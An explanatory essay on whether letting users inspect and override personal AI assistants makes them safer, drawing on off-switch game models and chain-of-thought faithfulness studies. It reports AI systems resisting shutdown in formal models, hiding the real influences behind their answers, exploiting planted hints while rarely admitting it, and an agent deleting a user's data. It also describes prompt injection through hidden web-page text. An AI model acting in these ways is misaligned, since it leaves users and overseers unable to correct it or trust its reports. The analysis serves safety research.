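# Whether Inspecting and Overriding a Personal AI Assistant Makes It Safer

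## What users can inspect and override in a personal AI assistant

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that answers questions and carries out tasks for one person, often with access to that person's mail, files, accounts or devices. Companies also sell these systems as "personal agents". In *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, Shivam distinguishes them from chatbots, which mostly reply within a conversation, and from older voice assistants, which relied on predefined commands. Instead of just recommending a hotel, as a chatbot might, a personal assistant can open the hotel's website, fill in the form and pay.

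Three large companies released personal AI assistants to the public in 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can send email, book travel, fill out web forms, negotiate for the user and pay at checkout, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* cites a count of more than 10 million downloads in a little over a month.

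OpenAI's product is the dot, an assistant inside ChatGPT with its own browser and cloud computer. OpenAI launched dots in late September for its more expensive plans and opened them to the $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests using a dot to detect that a television bought weeks ago has become cheaper and, once the user approves, start a refund request.

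*Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) reports that Google's Tasks in Gemini, which began in May as Gemini Spark for paying subscribers, became free in six countries on 17 November. The feature connects with more than 60 apps, can log in with saved passwords and can pay through Google Pay. In Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, a company executive describes having it phone two car dealerships at once and put the resulting appointment in his calendar.

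All three companies let users inspect the assistant, which means looking at its plan, reasoning, actions, memory or settings. They also let users override it, which means refusing, stopping, correcting, undoing or switching off something it does.

### Booking a trip from an inbox

Suppose a user receives an email invitation to a two-day conference in another city and tells the assistant to book a flight and a hotel, put both in the calendar and reply to the organiser. No single product offers every control described below, so this example combines controls from several, including Magentic-UI, a research system for agents that browse the web.

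Users can set some controls before a task starts. They decide which accounts to connect and how much access each connection gives. In Muse, for example, they can let the assistant read mail but not send it. They can also write standing rules, which are advance instructions to allow, ask about or forbid a kind of action. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling a dot to draft messages without sending them, and making clear that a budget is not permission to buy. Google lets users set a hard spending cap.

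The assistant then draws up a plan to read the invitation, check the calendar, compare flights and hotels, book them, and reply. Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan before any step runs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants museum tickets and changes the plan to favour the museums' own websites over third-party sellers. The traveller could likewise change the plan to favour the airline's own website.

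While working, the assistant may show displayed reasoning, the text that it presents as its thinking. A traveller who reads "returning Thursday night because Friday morning is busy" can catch a wrong assumption, for example because the Friday meeting has moved. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) identified visible thoughts, plans and actions as one of six recurring design patterns across 22 systems that work in several steps and call tools.

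Users can watch some assistants work on screen. Meta's agent Muse works in a browser that the user can see, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that users can open a dot's computer and watch it work. Some systems have what Feng and colleagues call watch mode, which requires the user to supervise the agent directly on sensitive sites such as banks and email. OpenAI's earlier browser agent, Operator, stopped taking its regular screenshots on those sites.

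The approval request, a prompt to allow or deny one proposed action, appears at the payment page. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, so the trip would produce at least three prompts, for the flight, the hotel and the reply. Google's version asks before it clicks "Buy" unless the user has approved the purchase in advance. TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free* describes a test in which Gemini prepared the return form for a sweater and asked whether to submit it, and the reviewer held off.

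If something goes wrong on the booking site, the traveller can take over and operate the browser directly. Google says that on some sites Gemini completes most of the task and hands control back to the user for the final click. Users can usually stop the assistant too, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says they can pause a dot at any time. It is less clear what a pause does to a half-finished booking. Feng and colleagues point out that a system might abort immediately or finish the current step, and that designers also have to work out how to reverse actions. The case of Summer Yue, a Meta employee whose data an OpenClaw agent deleted after she gave it access to her email, illustrates the problem.

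Once the trip is booked, the user can read the log, or action trace, which shows what the assistant did through a list of steps, tool uses and screenshots. Meta promises an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. Gear Live (2026) raised the concern that Meta writes that trail and enforces the limits on its own product. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* describes an activity view for dots where users can review recent results and delete assignments they no longer need.

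Deleting an assignment does not undo what the assistant has already done, and undo is the least consistently available control. The traveller can remove a calendar entry with a click, but the airline may charge for a cancellation, and the organiser has already read the email. Muse's payment partner, Link, guarantees returns on eligible purchases, which lets users reverse some shopping mistakes but not a mistaken email.

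The assistant may also store details from the trip, such as that the user likes aisle seats, or wrongly infer that the user always flies business class. Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) explains that on ChatGPT's memory page, a user can type a correction, overwrite part of the stored summary or, for some items, tell ChatGPT not to mention them again. To remove a memory fully, the user has to delete both the memory and the conversation it came from.

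Dots let users inspect and override less at launch. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reported that, at the end of September, users could not view or edit a dot's individual memories, and disconnecting an app stopped new access but did not erase what the dot had saved. Users could reset the dot, which deleted its memories, conversations and scheduled tasks.

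Feature switches are the coarsest controls. The user can disconnect the mail account, turn memory off, or refuse to let conversations be used to train models. OpenAI has made many of its switches available through one page, the Privacy Center, which India TV News' *ChatGPT Privacy Center rolling out soon* describes as a guide to existing settings and not a replacement for them.

An agent often runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that limits what it can reach. Feng and colleagues found that many systems tell users there is a sandbox, but few report on its condition. They want interfaces to show whether the sandbox is working, for example whether any activity has leaked out of it.

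Inspecting an assistant does not by itself change what it does. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a user has to find and define a problem before taking control to correct it. If the assistant has picked a hotel for the wrong week, a takeover button doesn't help until the traveller notices the dates.

### Restricting and permissive overrides

A restricting override makes the assistant do less, while a permissive override makes it do more or act with fewer checks. Users can often find both on the same screen.

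| Control | Restricting use | Permissive use |
|---|---|---|
| Account connection | Let the assistant read mail only | Let it send mail as well |
| Approval request | Deny the hotel booking | Choose "Always allow" for requests of that kind |
| Spending cap | Lower it | Raise or remove it |
| Standing rule | Draft replies and never send them | Reply to organisers without asking |
| Plan | Strike out a step | Add a step |
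| Feature switch | Turn background research off | Turn it on |

A few overrides fit neither column. If a user swaps one airline for another, the assistant still does about as much as before. A traveller who takes over the browser and buys the ticket has restricted the assistant but hasn't prevented the purchase.

Whether an override restricts the assistant or gives it more freedom matters a good deal for safety. When a restricting override goes wrong, the user usually loses a benefit. For example, the refused flight sells out, or a stop halfway through leaves the user with a flight but no hotel. Those losses can hurt, but they are generally limited by the value of the task. A permissive override lets more things go wrong, and it tends to last, because one click on "Always allow" covers future actions that the user has not seen. It also helps attackers. A hotel's web page can contain hidden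 text that the assistant reads as an instruction (prompt injection), and if the user has switched off confirmation, the assistant can act on that text without asking. Feng and colleagues also warn of malicious rules that disable an agent's built-in safeguards, and they think systems will have to detect and remove such rules.

Designers can treat overrides that loosen an assistant's limits differently from overrides that tighten them. A dot does background research without being asked, and OpenAI keeps that research close to read-only. The dot can read the sources that the user has opened to it and take notes for itself, but it has no direct means of messaging anyone, editing anything in a connected app or operating a browser. Search Engine Journal notes that a user's custom rules can loosen or tighten the dot's behaviour elsewhere but cannot lift these limits. When a company advertises "more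 control", it could mean either kind, and an assistant that lets its user turn off every safeguard may well be more dangerous because of the control it gives.

### What counts as a safety property

A safety property is a feature of a system that lowers the expected harm from its use. Expected harm is a sum over everything that might go wrong, with each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity:

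E[H] = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

For the trip, h₁ might be the cost of a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date and h₂ the damage from a private email sent to the organiser. A control is a safety property if E[H] is lower with the control than without it, for the same assistant, kind of user and tasks. The comparison depends on how people use the control. An approval button that everyone presses without reading does not change any p. Harm to third parties such as the organiser also counts, since they did not choose the assistant.

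People also want control over software for reasons other than safety. One way to separate these reasons from safety is to ask whether a control would still be worth having if it never prevented any harm, and often it would. One such reason is autonomy. A traveller may want to choose the hotel even if the assistant would choose well. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) defends showing the plan before any significant action largely on grounds of autonomy, as a way to establish informed consent.

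Privacy rights are another reason to give users control. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and California's Consumer Privacy Act require companies to offer consent and opt-out controls, and those rights apply even without proof that a particular piece of data would have hurt anyone. Mozilla has defended the off switch for AI features in its Firefox browser on the grounds of consumer choice.

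These reasons are easily confused with safety. Feng and colleagues argue that governments already regulate interfaces to keep consumers safe, and they cite one-click unsubscribe buttons in marketing email, accessibility law and privacy consent screens. These examples show that a government can require a button. But an unsubscribe link mainly serves choice, and accessibility law mainly serves equal access, so neither is much evidence that a required button reduces harm. The categories do overlap. Someone who deletes a passport number from an assistant's memory exercises a privacy right and also leaves less for a thief to steal, though only the second effect counts towards safety.

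### Three answers to the safety question

The most optimistic view is that letting people see what the assistant is doing and refuse it is enough to reduce harm. Hardly anyone defends this view without qualification. Meta comes closest, because its launch announcement lists the audit trail, the check before purchases and the choice of app permissions among Muse's privacy, safety and security protections. But the same list includes Sentinel, a separate agent that must approve anything Muse does on the internet, so Meta is not relying on users alone. The optimistic view still has a decent argument behind it, since users can catch mistakes the assistant cannot. A traveller may know that a conference has moved to June when nothing in the inbox shows it, and refusing at the payment page prevents that payment whatever caused the assistant's mistake.

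A sceptic would keep the controls but deny that they are a safety measure. On this view, an approval prompt serves autonomy, a memory page serves privacy and an off switch serves choice, while protection has to come from parts of the system that work when the user is not paying attention. Mozilla's appeal to choice fits this account of what the controls are for, but does not commit Mozilla to denying that they improve safety. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues lend that denial some support, concluding that the standard practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". But they are not full sceptics, because they expect user review to remain critical even as models improve, partly because users' idea of a correct result shifts during the task.

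Feng and colleagues fairly explicitly hold the remaining view, that the controls help only under certain conditions. They write that the benefits of visible reasoning depend on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually led to the output. They add that requiring a user to watch does not guarantee attention, and that an interruption works only as well as the system handles actions already in progress. Meta's executives lean the same way, acknowledging to Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead to reflexive approval and undermine safety.

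The disagreement over whether these controls make an assistant safer is mostly about facts: whether the assistant's display is accurate, whether people notice errors in it, whether they use the approvals and settings, whether a stop command works in time, and whether the controls themselves cause harm. If the answers are usually favourable in everyday use, the view that controls help under certain conditions ends up close to the optimistic view that they generally help. If the answers are rarely favourable, sceptics are right to doubt that the controls improve safety, and the case for the controls has to rest on autonomy, privacy and choice.

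## Calculating what a control is worth

A fairly simple calculation shows which of the disputed facts matter most. It has to include how often the user stops a bad action and what the user gives up to be able to stop it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

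Causal power means that the person can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A broken stop button gives the user only a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, even if imperfectly, to recognise a risk and know what would avert it.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it, which takes attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns high rankings for people of colour may have the power, knowledge and self-control, but the oversight is still ineffective.

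All of this comes in degrees. Sterz and colleagues use "effective" to mean effective enough for the context, and they leave open how much is enough.

They were writing about people whose job is to oversee high-risk systems, as the EU's AI Act requires. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make that assumption explicit in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, saying that organisations have to designate overseers, train them and give them a defined role. Travellers aren't trained to oversee a hotel booking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users of an agent also have to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing consequences. Sterz and colleagues count such double roles among the things that undermine fitting intentions, and someone who wants the trip booked before dinner has a reason to approve a doubtful step.

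Knowing what the task is for gives the home user one advantage over many professional overseers. So the four conditions still apply at home, but a user is likely to meet some much better than others.

### From a mistake to a correction

Suppose the assistant has picked a hotel for the wrong week. The user can prevent the mistake only if five things happen in order. The rates in the table are made up for illustration.

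| What has to happen | Conditions it depends on | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows the wrong dates | Epistemic access | 0.9 |
| The user notices them | Epistemic access, self-control | 0.4 |
| The user understands that they are a mistake | Epistemic access | 0.9 |
| The user acts before the payment goes through | Self-control, fitting intentions | 0.8 |
| The system obeys | Causal power | 0.95 |

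Multiplying the rates gives the share of such mistakes that the user prevents:

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25

The user prevents about one mistake in four, although every step except noticing works at least 80% of the time.

The multiplication is valid only if each rate is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.8, for example, has to be the share of mistakes stopped in time among those the user has seen and understood. Taking each rate from a different study, with different people and tasks, could make the result quite wrong. Someone watching closely enough to notice a wrong date is probably also quicker than average to stop the payment.

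Improving the weakest link helps most because it has the most room to improve. Even if everything except noticing worked perfectly, the user would prevent only 40% of mistakes. Making the stop command perfectly reliable raises the share of mistakes prevented from 0.246 to 0.259, a difference hardly anyone would detect, while doubling the rate of noticing to 0.8 doubles that share to 0.49. If any link is at zero, as with a pseudo-option, the user prevents no mistakes, however well the other links work.

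An overall catch rate can also mislead, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the assistant has a 5% chance of booking a ticket for the wrong date, which costs $300, and a 1% chance of sending the organiser a private email, which does $3,000 of damage. The expected harm is $15 + $30 = $45. If the user catches half of the wrong tickets but only one in twenty of the wrong emails, they catch over 40% of all mistakes but avert only $9 of the expected harm, or 20%. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

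### The off-switch game

A user with a veto will sometimes refuse good actions as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model both kinds of refusal in *The Off-Switch Game*, although they built the model to find out when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off.

In their game, a robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U and the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off, with the same payoffs. The robot's only goal is to benefit the human, so the two share every payoff. The model can therefore also measure the value of the human's veto, which equals whatever the robot gains by waiting for the human's decision.

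Acting at once yields E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. A perfect judge allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting for one yields E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0. If the action could be either good or bad, the gain is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never leaves a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here, the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero.

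Suppose the assistant is about to pay for a non-refundable hotel room. The booking is right with probability 0.9, in which case it is worth +10 to the user, and wrong with probability 0.1, in which case it is worth −50.

| Who decides | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts without asking | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| A perfect judge | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| A user who approves 93% of requests regardless of merit | 0.93 × 4 + 0.07 × 0 | 3.72 |

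The perfect judge's veto is worth 5, the expected loss it removes. A veto held by the user who approves 93% of everything is worse than no veto, because that user refuses good and bad bookings alike, and here the good ones are worth more in total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in general, if the human's choice doesn't depend on U, waiting is never better than the best the robot could do without asking. They compare such a human to a bolt of lightning that happens to switch the robot off.

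By refusing 7% of bad bookings, the careless user still cuts the expected harm from 5 to 4.65, so the veto counts as a safety property under the narrow definition. But it gives up 0.63 of benefit to prevent 0.35 of harm. An assistant that never did anything would be even safer, so a reduction in harm is not enough to show that a control is worth having.

### When a veto is worth having

Most users' decisions are neither always right nor random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) generalised the model to any belief about U and any pattern of human error. They showed that five numbers are enough to calculate what the control is worth: the probability that the action is good, the average value of a good action, the average value of a bad action, the probability that the human allows a good action, and the probability that the human stops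 a bad one.

Their result is easier to use in different notation, with a term added for the user's attention. Let q be the probability that an action is bad, G the average benefit of a good action, and L the average loss from a bad one. Let b be the share of bad actions that the user blocks, r the share of good actions that the user blocks, and c the value of the attention that one request takes up.

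Without a veto, the expected value is (1 − q)G − qL.

With a veto, it is (1 − q)(1 − r)G − q(1 − b)L − c.

Subtracting the value without the veto from the value with it leaves qbL − (1 − q)rG − c. The veto is therefore worth having when

qbL > (1 − q)rG + c

In words, the harm blocked must exceed the value of the good actions wrongly refused plus the cost of attention.

For the hotel booking, the catch rate from the chain is 0.25. If the user also wrongly refuses 3% of good bookings, the veto blocks 0.1 × 0.25 × 50 = 1.25 in harm and loses 0.9 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.27 in wrong refusals. The veto is then worth having as long as the burden of reading the request is less than 0.98. If the user wrongly refused 14% of good bookings, the veto would lose value even if reading the request took no effort.

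Leaving attention aside, the condition is a comparison of two ratios:

b / r > (1 − q)G / qL

The right-hand side is 9 / 5 = 1.8 for the hotel, so the user has to be at least 1.8 times as likely to refuse a bad booking as a good one. The user who approves 93% of good and bad bookings alike has a ratio of 1. But a user with a 93% approval rate isn't necessarily careless. One who refused only bad bookings would block 70% of them and raise the expected value from 4 to 7.5. A measured approval rate is therefore not much evidence about safety unless it is broken down into good and bad bookings.

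Under this condition, a veto can also start to do net harm as the assistant improves. Suppose only 1% of bookings are bad, while the user's habits stay the same. The harm blocked falls to 0.125 and the loss from wrong refusals is about 0.3, so a veto that helped with the worse assistant now does more harm than good. Raising the loss from a bad action to 500 reverses this, since the harm blocked rises to 1.25. So as assistants become more reliable, the case for asking gets weaker for actions that can do little harm but stays strong for those that can do a lot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a compatible recommendation on practical grounds. It holds that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and that human oversight needs defined decision points matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

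If an assistant is bad enough, the right baseline is not using it, rather than letting it act without asking. With a loss of 100 instead of 50, an assistant that books without asking yields −1. The user who approves 93% of bookings regardless of merit gets −0.93, which is better but still below the 0 from not using the assistant. The more discerning user, who blocks 25% of bad bookings and refuses 3% of good ones, gets 1.23 before accounting for the attention that reviewing takes. The veto therefore makes delegating the booking sensible for that user, when it otherwise wouldn't be.

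The calculation undervalues real controls in one respect. The human in the game can only allow or refuse an action, but a traveller who notices that a booking is for the wrong week can change the dates and turn a −50 into a +10. Someone who wrongly refuses a good booking can often ask for it again if the room is still free. Controls that let users correct an action should therefore be worth more than a veto alone, if users notice errors at the same rate.

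### The cost of attention

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a household robot built on this assumption, which asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

Later models include the burden on the user. *The Oversight Game* (2025) applies a penalty for every query to the human, whether the human looks into it or simply trusts the AI. This matters because most requests are usually about good actions, and users have to read those too. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) subtracts separate penalties for interrupting the user and for asking a question, since an assistant can interrupt without asking anything.

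Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, measured how checking an agent's work affects the time a task takes. They watched eight people deal with agents' errors and found a common pattern of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing. They then built a model that places confirmation points to minimise the total expected time. In a further experiment, 48 participants monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, either with these intermediate checks or with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. A well-placed check can save more attention than it uses because the user has less work to redo, so c in the formula may even be negative. But the study didn't measure harm, and redoing a step doesn't help once the assistant has sent the wrong email.

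The formula also treats each request separately, while users may judge requests less reliably as they pile up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews, called its capacity. After that, each review lowered its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to check everything, compared with 42% when the system sent the reviewer only 64% of actions. At the three capacities Turan tried, the best share to send was between 64% and 72%.

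No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires. It would be a mistake to apply the 64% to a personal assistant, but the reasoning still applies. If a reviewer's attention runs down, every unnecessary request lowers b for later requests, so an assistant that asks more often can be less safe.

### Users who make mistakes

In the original paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider users who make mistakes. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of it.

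To make this precise, they consider a human who approves an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here β measures how erratic the human is. As β approaches zero the human becomes a perfect judge, and as it grows the decision approaches a coin toss. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ²S − |μ|C

S is the average rate at which the probability of approval rises as U rises, so it measures how well the human's decisions track value. C is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the human's approvals track value closely, but not when the robot has good reason for confidence and the human overrules it erratically. A robot that knows U for certain should wait only if the human makes no mistakes.

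Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against simply making the robot less certain. More uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, but past a certain point it also makes the robot less useful, because the robot can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing.

The erratic human in the original model is more helpful than many real users would be, because they make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. In the hotel example with β = 10, this human approves only 73% of good bookings but less than 1% of bad ones. The expected value is about 6.5, compared with 4 from acting without asking. But a user can easily miss that a hotel is booked for the wrong week, and a bigger loss doesn't make the date easier to notice. The chain of conditions fits this sort of mistake better, since the user approves the booking without realising anything is wrong. The original result is probably too optimistic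 for errors that are hard to see.

### Objections to the model

Much of the criticism concerns whether an AI system would wait for the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that if the robot can learn what the human wants from another source, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that programming errors in the robot's model of human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Freedman and Gleave illustrate this with an AI that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI attributes the request to a bias instead of treating it as evidence about what the user likes. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even if it did, it might not learn people's actual preferences.

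*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that the best possible robot obeys blindly if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human isn't, a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve that person better, provided it has a good model of them. That condition is hard for a consumer product to meet, and Carey's result shows what happens when the model is poor.

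Repeated interactions can also lead a robot to disobey. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which the human rejects the first proposal and tells the robot to shut off. An optimal robot stays on, because it might find something better to propose in the remaining 99 rounds. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut off" solves this problem. The failure is also fairly mild for a home user, since Freedman and Gleave note that the disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or gather information and are unlikely to take the action the human rejected.

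These objections matter less when ordinary software enforces the assistant's approval step, because the AI model then can't skip it, and more when the model itself decides which actions need approval. They are reasons to doubt the chain's 0.95 for the system obeying, but they don't affect the calculation of what a veto is worth once the system obeys.

Two other objections do affect that calculation. The payoffs in the game are the user's own, so harm to other people counts only as far as the user cares about it. Even a perfect judge of those payoffs might approve an email that embarrasses the organiser. For the calculation to measure safety, L has to include losses to third parties, and b has to reflect whether users bother to block the actions that cause them.

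The other objection is that the user may know less than the assistant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

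| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant never asks, it averages at most 0.5. If it always asks but the user can't tell which code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which yields 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the pair get 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off when the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

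Garber and colleagues also prove that if the user knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always leave the decision to the user without loss. In the file example, a user who could see which code the assistant had would approve the two good combinations, refuse the two bad ones and get 2, the best result available. If the assistant always asks, showing the user which code it has doubles what the user gets, but only if what it shows is true.

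## Checking whether the displayed reasoning reflects the decision

An assistant's display can be wrong about what the assistant did or why. If the assistant reports booking a hotel for the week of a conference but actually booked the week after, the user can catch the error by opening the hotel's confirmation email. A false reason is harder to catch. If the assistant reports choosing the hotel for its location but actually followed text planted in the hotel's web page, the dates, price and confirmation are all in order, and no outside record shows the real reason. Faithfulness concerns whether the displayed reason is the real one.

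### What assistants show

Before answering, a reasoning model generates a chain of thought, text that works through the problem step by step. The company that runs the assistant can show users the raw text or a shortened version, or hide it. Users may also see other things that look like explanations.

| Display | How it is produced | What the user can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The model generates it before the answer | Whether something influenced the model without appearing in the text |
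| Summary of the reasoning | A model shortens the raw text | What the summary left out |
| Action trace | Software records tool uses, pages and screenshots | Why the assistant took each step |
| Cited sources | The assistant attaches links to its answer | Whether the linked page determined the answer |
| Explanation given afterwards | The model generates new text when the user asks why | Whether the text describes the earlier decision or only a plausible reason for it |

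Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, say that ChatGPT and Gemini usually show abbreviated reasoning. They found that seeing this reasoning made people agree with an AI more, even when they knew something the AI didn't. Makers of newer personal assistants mostly advertise displays of actions, such as Muse's audit trail and the activity view for dots.

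Raw reasoning is easiest to get from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI limits access to its models' raw reasoning, even for outside testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. It had no access to the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

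Researchers have mostly tested raw reasoning, but many users read summaries. A summary can omit an influence on the decision that the raw text mentioned, and is unlikely to restore one that the raw text left out. In an action trace, a line such as "checked the cancellation terms" might be recorded by the software or written by the model about itself. An evaluator needs to find out which, because only the software's record is independent of the model's account.

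### Planting a hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain option. If a model gave one answer without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it, they took the hint to have influenced the model, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. The measure is

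faithfulness rate = (runs where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it) / (runs where the hint changed the answer)

According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the displayed reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. In another test, training led models to exploit hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

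These models are now old. Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, most of them newer. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted how faithful it was.

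Young measured 74.8% faithfulness for DeepSeek-R1, compared with an earlier figure of 39% for nominally the same model. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more statements as acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Because such figures depend heavily on the test, the difference does not show that faithfulness has doubled, and comparisons within one study are safer.

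Young also compared five kinds of hint using two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words first and sent only the unmatched cases to a panel of judging models.

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keyword search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
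| Data tags in the question mark this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result for the professor's opinion is probably the most informative. The opinion nearly always appeared in the reasoning, but the judge often found that the reasoning didn't present it as a reason for the answer. Similarly, a traveller might read that the assistant has seen a colleague's email recommending a hotel, then read an argument for that hotel based entirely on price.

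The two hints with the lowest rates under the stricter judge also resemble inputs a personal assistant handles all the time. An earlier answer is like a stored memory, and a professor's opinion is like a recommendation in an inbox. The experiment used exam questions and the models took no actions, so the percentages don't apply to bookings, but they suggest which influences an evaluator should test.

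Young also ran a rougher keyword search, which found the hint in about 87.5% of the raw reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though an answer is shorter than the reasoning behind it and may leave out much for no particular reason. Either way, someone who reads only the answer would miss most of the influences that appear in the raw reasoning.

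### Asking the assistant why

A user who can't see the raw reasoning can ask for an explanation afterwards. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this with 11 models, using exam questions that contained misleading hints. When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of runs. Mehta then asked each model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4% of cases, the model confirmed it had noticed one.

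The evidence doesn't really support Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The follow-up question came in the same conversation, so a model could find the hint by rereading the original question, even if the hint had played no part in its answer. The wording of the follow-up also encouraged models to say yes. When Mehta instead told the models in advance to look for hints and report them, they did so in every run of the main experiment, but in a separate test they also reported hints in 68.2% of runs that contained none. The instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models more likely to follow misleading hints.

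The 20.7% covers every run, including those in which the model ignored the hint. An explanation doesn't have to mention a hint that made no difference, so the 20.7% is also not a faithfulness rate.

Asking "Did that email influence you?" is therefore a poor way to find out whether it did. "Why did you choose this hotel?" is less leading, but the reply is still new text, and a model may have no reliable way to recover what produced its earlier choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model often notes that it cannot introspect reliably. The company also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

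### Reasoning that reveals less

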